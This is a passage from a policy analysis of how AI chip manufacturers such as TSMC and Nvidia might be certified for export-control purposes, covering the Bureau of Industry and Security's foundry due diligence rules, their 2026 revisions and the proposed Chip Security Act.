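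Nvidia may be the most important site. It writes the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and can send out new versions after the sale. If the location feature is in the firmware, an update signed with Nvidia's key could remove it from chips that had no defects when they left the factory. Coleman's panel thought military chips were at greater risk during design than during wafer manufacturing, and the firmware makes this even more likely to be true of AI chips.

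A trusted flow ends when the chip is delivered, but much of the known trouble with AI chips comes later. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Certifying the factories wouldn't stop this smuggling, but it would make a later location check harder for smugglers to defeat.

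### Two kinds of certifier

The National Academies committee discussed both the Trusted Foundry Program and the military's need for "very large volumes" of advanced chips for AI. It considered how the Pentagon could buy those chips, but not how anyone could certify their makers for other purposes. The comparison below is an analogy based on how the two industries work and does not describe any official plan.

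| | Trusted Foundry Program | Certifying AI chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 83 in 2023, many of them small | A few foundries and advanced packagers, but many more server assemblers |
| Certifier's buying power | Weak, with under 1 percent of the chip market | Possibly none, so it would have to rely on export law |
| Location and ownership | Mostly in the United States, with special agreements for foreign owners | Mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and foreign-owned |
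| Who benefits from honest certification | The Pentagon, which uses the chips | Governments and the public, more than the buyer or seller |
| Volume | Often hundreds or thousands of one design | Millions of accelerators a year |
| What can be checked on the finished chip | Whether it works as specified, but not reliably whether it hides a Trojan | Whether the feature responds, but not reliably whether someone can bypass it |

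The small number of factories would make certification easier. Only a few foundries can make restricted AI chips, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The Bureau therefore put the reporting duties on the foundries, which could help verify the much larger number of designers and packagers they work with. A certifier with a permanent team at a few TSMC sites could see a large share of the world's production.

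Large volumes would also make certification much cheaper per chip. The highest and most doubtful estimate for adding classified protection to a commercial factory is $5 billion. Even that, spread over 10 million accelerators that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, would add only $500 per chip. For a radar program that needs 1,000 chips, it would add $5 million per chip.

Inspection benefits less from volume. If a laboratory tested a random sample of 300 chips and found no alterations, up to 1 percent of all the chips could still be altered. That limit might be acceptable for a weapon, but 1 percent of two million AI accelerators is 20,000, enough for a large AI data center. To lower the limit to 200 altered chips, the laboratory would have to destroy about 30,000 chips in testing.

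The certifier could test the required feature without destroying the chip, by having every accelerator answer a challenge before it leaves the factory and checking its identity against the register. But ruling out a hidden bypass would be as hard as ruling out a Trojan in a military chip, because a chip with a bypass can still give the right answer.

The best argument against certification is probably that a certifier couldn't count on either the buyer or the seller to report a problem. A radar program suffers if its supplier cheats, so it has a reason to complain. The owner of an AI data center loses nothing if a chip's location feature fails, and may even prefer a chip that nobody can track. Chip designers benefit from extra sales. In November 2026, federal investigators were looking into whether someone had unlawfully rerouted Nvidia chips, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning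 From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

Factory workers might report violations. The Senate has passed a bill to set up a whistleblower incentive program for illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The program targets smuggling, so it might not help an engineer who noticed that the wafer count was wrong but didn't know where the extra wafers had gone.

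Foreign sites are also a serious obstacle, though DMEA has accredited plants abroad. American officials would need permission from both TSMC and Taiwan's government to station inspectors in TSMC's plants. TSMC's other customers compete with Nvidia and would worry about what the inspectors might see. If the certificates were meant to support an agreement between countries, China would also have little reason to trust American inspectors.

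The United States can put pressure on foreign factories through its export rules, which cover many chips made abroad because the factories depend on American technology, software and tools. This gives the Commerce Department far more influence over TSMC than the Pentagon could get from its small orders. But the department couldn't easily carry out its strongest threat, refusing to certify TSMC, because that would cut off most American AI companies along with TSMC's other customers. The department would be about as dependent on TSMC as the Pentagon was on IBM. Fines and extra inspections would be more credible penalties.

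### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau's January 2025 rule is the closest existing equivalent to certification for AI chip makers. Chips above a performance limit need a license for export to China, but a foundry may have to rely on its customer to say how powerful a new design is. The Bureau had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products that had high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit.

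A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not be able to tell whether the result exceeded the threshold, because its contract could forbid it from analyzing the design file. The Bureau adds that a chip's performance can be hard to work out from the file.

The rule therefore shifts the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager wants to export an advanced logic chip, the Bureau presumes that it is a restricted data center chip and needs a license. The presumption covers chips made at the 16- or 14-nanometer node or below, and chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that without the presumption, less powerful chips not meant for data centers would escape the worldwide license requirement.

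Under the 2025 version, the companies could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip came from a designer that the government had approved, or that met its conditions for "authorized" status.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and confirmed that the finished product had few enough transistors. The basic limit was 30 billion.
- An approved packaging company confirmed the same thing.

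Suppose a little-known company in Singapore orders a 7-nanometer chip with 20 billion transistors and says it is for security cameras. The foundry can't check what the customer will do with it. But the presumption no longer applies if an approved packager confirms that each finished product contains one of these chips and no other logic chip, because the total is then under 30 billion transistors. Two of the chips in one package would bring the total to 40 billion, and the presumption would stand.

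The Bureau chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows which node it used and can work out the transistor count with the packager. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the Bureau accepted statements from foundries and packagers because they could make a "reliable assessment". These statements are evidence about the product, unlike DMEA's accreditation.

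The approved lists are closer to DMEA's system. In January 2025 they had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, and 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. Some defense suppliers were also on them, including BAE Systems as a designer and GlobalFoundries as a packager. Both companies therefore had approval from two parts of the government for quite different purposes.

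For a Blackwell accelerator, the lists covered Nvidia as designer and TSMC as packager. SK Hynix, King Yuan and Foxconn weren't on either list, but this doesn't mean that the government distrusted them. The rule requires a reliable statement about the processor, regardless of who made the memory or built the server. Nvidia's approval means that the government trusts it to say correctly which restrictions apply, but doesn't let it sell Blackwell freely.

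A committee of several government agencies decides who goes on the lists. It considers a company's export record, ownership, headquarters, business relationships and ability to prevent misuse. It also considers whether to visit the site first, but the Bureau says it approved the original packagers using public information and other information available to the government. DMEA, by contrast, audits each site for each service. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, or in a country under a US arms embargo such as China, can't get on either list.

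The Bureau based the application process on its Validated End-User program, which approves trustworthy foreign buyers, rather than on DMEA's accreditation. This helps explain why the application's questions are mostly about whether a company will obey export law.

"Authorized" designers are an intermediate group. They must be based in Taiwan or certain countries that the US trusts on export controls, have no parent company in a restricted place, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry fills in a form about each one, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has given a freight company as the final destination. If an answer looks suspicious, the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

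Every three months, the foundry sends the Bureau these details, along with the products and quantities it has sold for each authorized designer. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025. They are close to the production count that an AI chip certifier would want, but under this rule they leave out approved designers, which include the companies that design most of the world's AI accelerators, such as Nvidia.

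That makes sense for a rule aimed at front companies. It would also be fairly easy to change, since the foundries already know how many wafers they make for Nvidia, and the Bureau says it can impose reporting requirements on approved companies that cause concern. Someone would still have to check the foundry's figures to get an accurate count. The rule also doesn't ask foundries to show that nobody has tampered with a chip or copied its keys.

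### Changes in 2026

The rule is still in force, but the Bureau has changed it twice this year. Designers that wanted to remain authorized originally had until April 13, 2026, to apply for approval. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. Those that apply in time may keep their authorized status for 180 days while they wait for a decision.

A rule can be in force without anyone enforcing it. In August, a House member called on the government to make chipmakers check their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

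The bigger change took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need an export license. It also extends the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert chips. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

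A packager's transistor count may therefore no longer be enough for the company in Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limits apply to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

Korean companies expect to be affected. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says Washington has sharply cut back the approved-packager route, which it calls a "fast track", to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in other countries. It warns that this could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers because foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

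An honest packager can count a chip's transistors but may not know who is behind the order, so certifying packagers did little about shell companies. A scheme that certified AI chip factories without also checking their customers would have the same weakness. The new rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027, so the Bureau may change it again.

Another rule already requires a promise about factory production. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to China. Its rule requires the exporter to certify that making the chips won't take foundry capacity away from similar or better products for American customers. An outsider could hardly check this without TSMC's production records. The issue is less urgent for now because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, Faisal reports.

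### Bills to put verification features in chips

The most important proposal for AI chip verification is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. An early version would have required location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would then have spent up to a year studying further measures, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is used for. It could have made some of them compulsory within another two years.

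The text became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including the signal-based location check and a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site. A company headquartered in the United States could also certify that it still had all its chips, if the Commerce Department accepted that the company kept them under secure control.

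The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The amended bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring a mechanism on exported chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would choose the mechanism, which could be as simple as an audit.

The bill isn't law yet. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add it to the annual defense bill, along with two others on chip exports, according to Faisal. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances look good, though the final wording could still change.

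In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, a member of the association, didn't confirm this or put it in writing.

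Other evidence supports Foster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay using Nvidia's older H100 chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The basic idea works, but a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show how well it would work against well-funded smugglers who have the chips in hand.

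Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches", features that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly doesn't require anything that could hinder a chip's operation. A feature that only reported a chip's location would do less harm if it went wrong, but it would still need a key that nobody else had.

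The mechanisms in the House texts all concern chips that have already been sold. The on-site audits would take place at the customer's "approved destination", not at TSMC or King Yuan. An American company's certification would cover the chips it owned, not the number the factory made. Location checks through software or firmware come closest to needing assurance at the factory, but the listed option specifies only a trusted server and a "secure" mechanism, not who would check the keys during manufacturing.

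How much factory certification matters depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. If the department relied on audits, an inspector could compare serial numbers in a data center with the sales records, and certification would add little beyond a reliable count of chips. If it relied on signed location signals, a leaked set of keys could defeat the system for many chips at once.

Audits can also fail if the company being inspected knows the date. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, rightly points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. A customer that knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day. A factory could similarly tidy up its scrap records before a scheduled visit, so a certifier would want to arrive unannounced or keep staff there all the time.

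The study in the early version of the bill would have been a good opportunity to work out what factories should have to prove. Tamper prevention depends heavily on how the chip is designed and where its keys are created, and it is much cheaper to decide both before the masks are made than after the chips have been sold.
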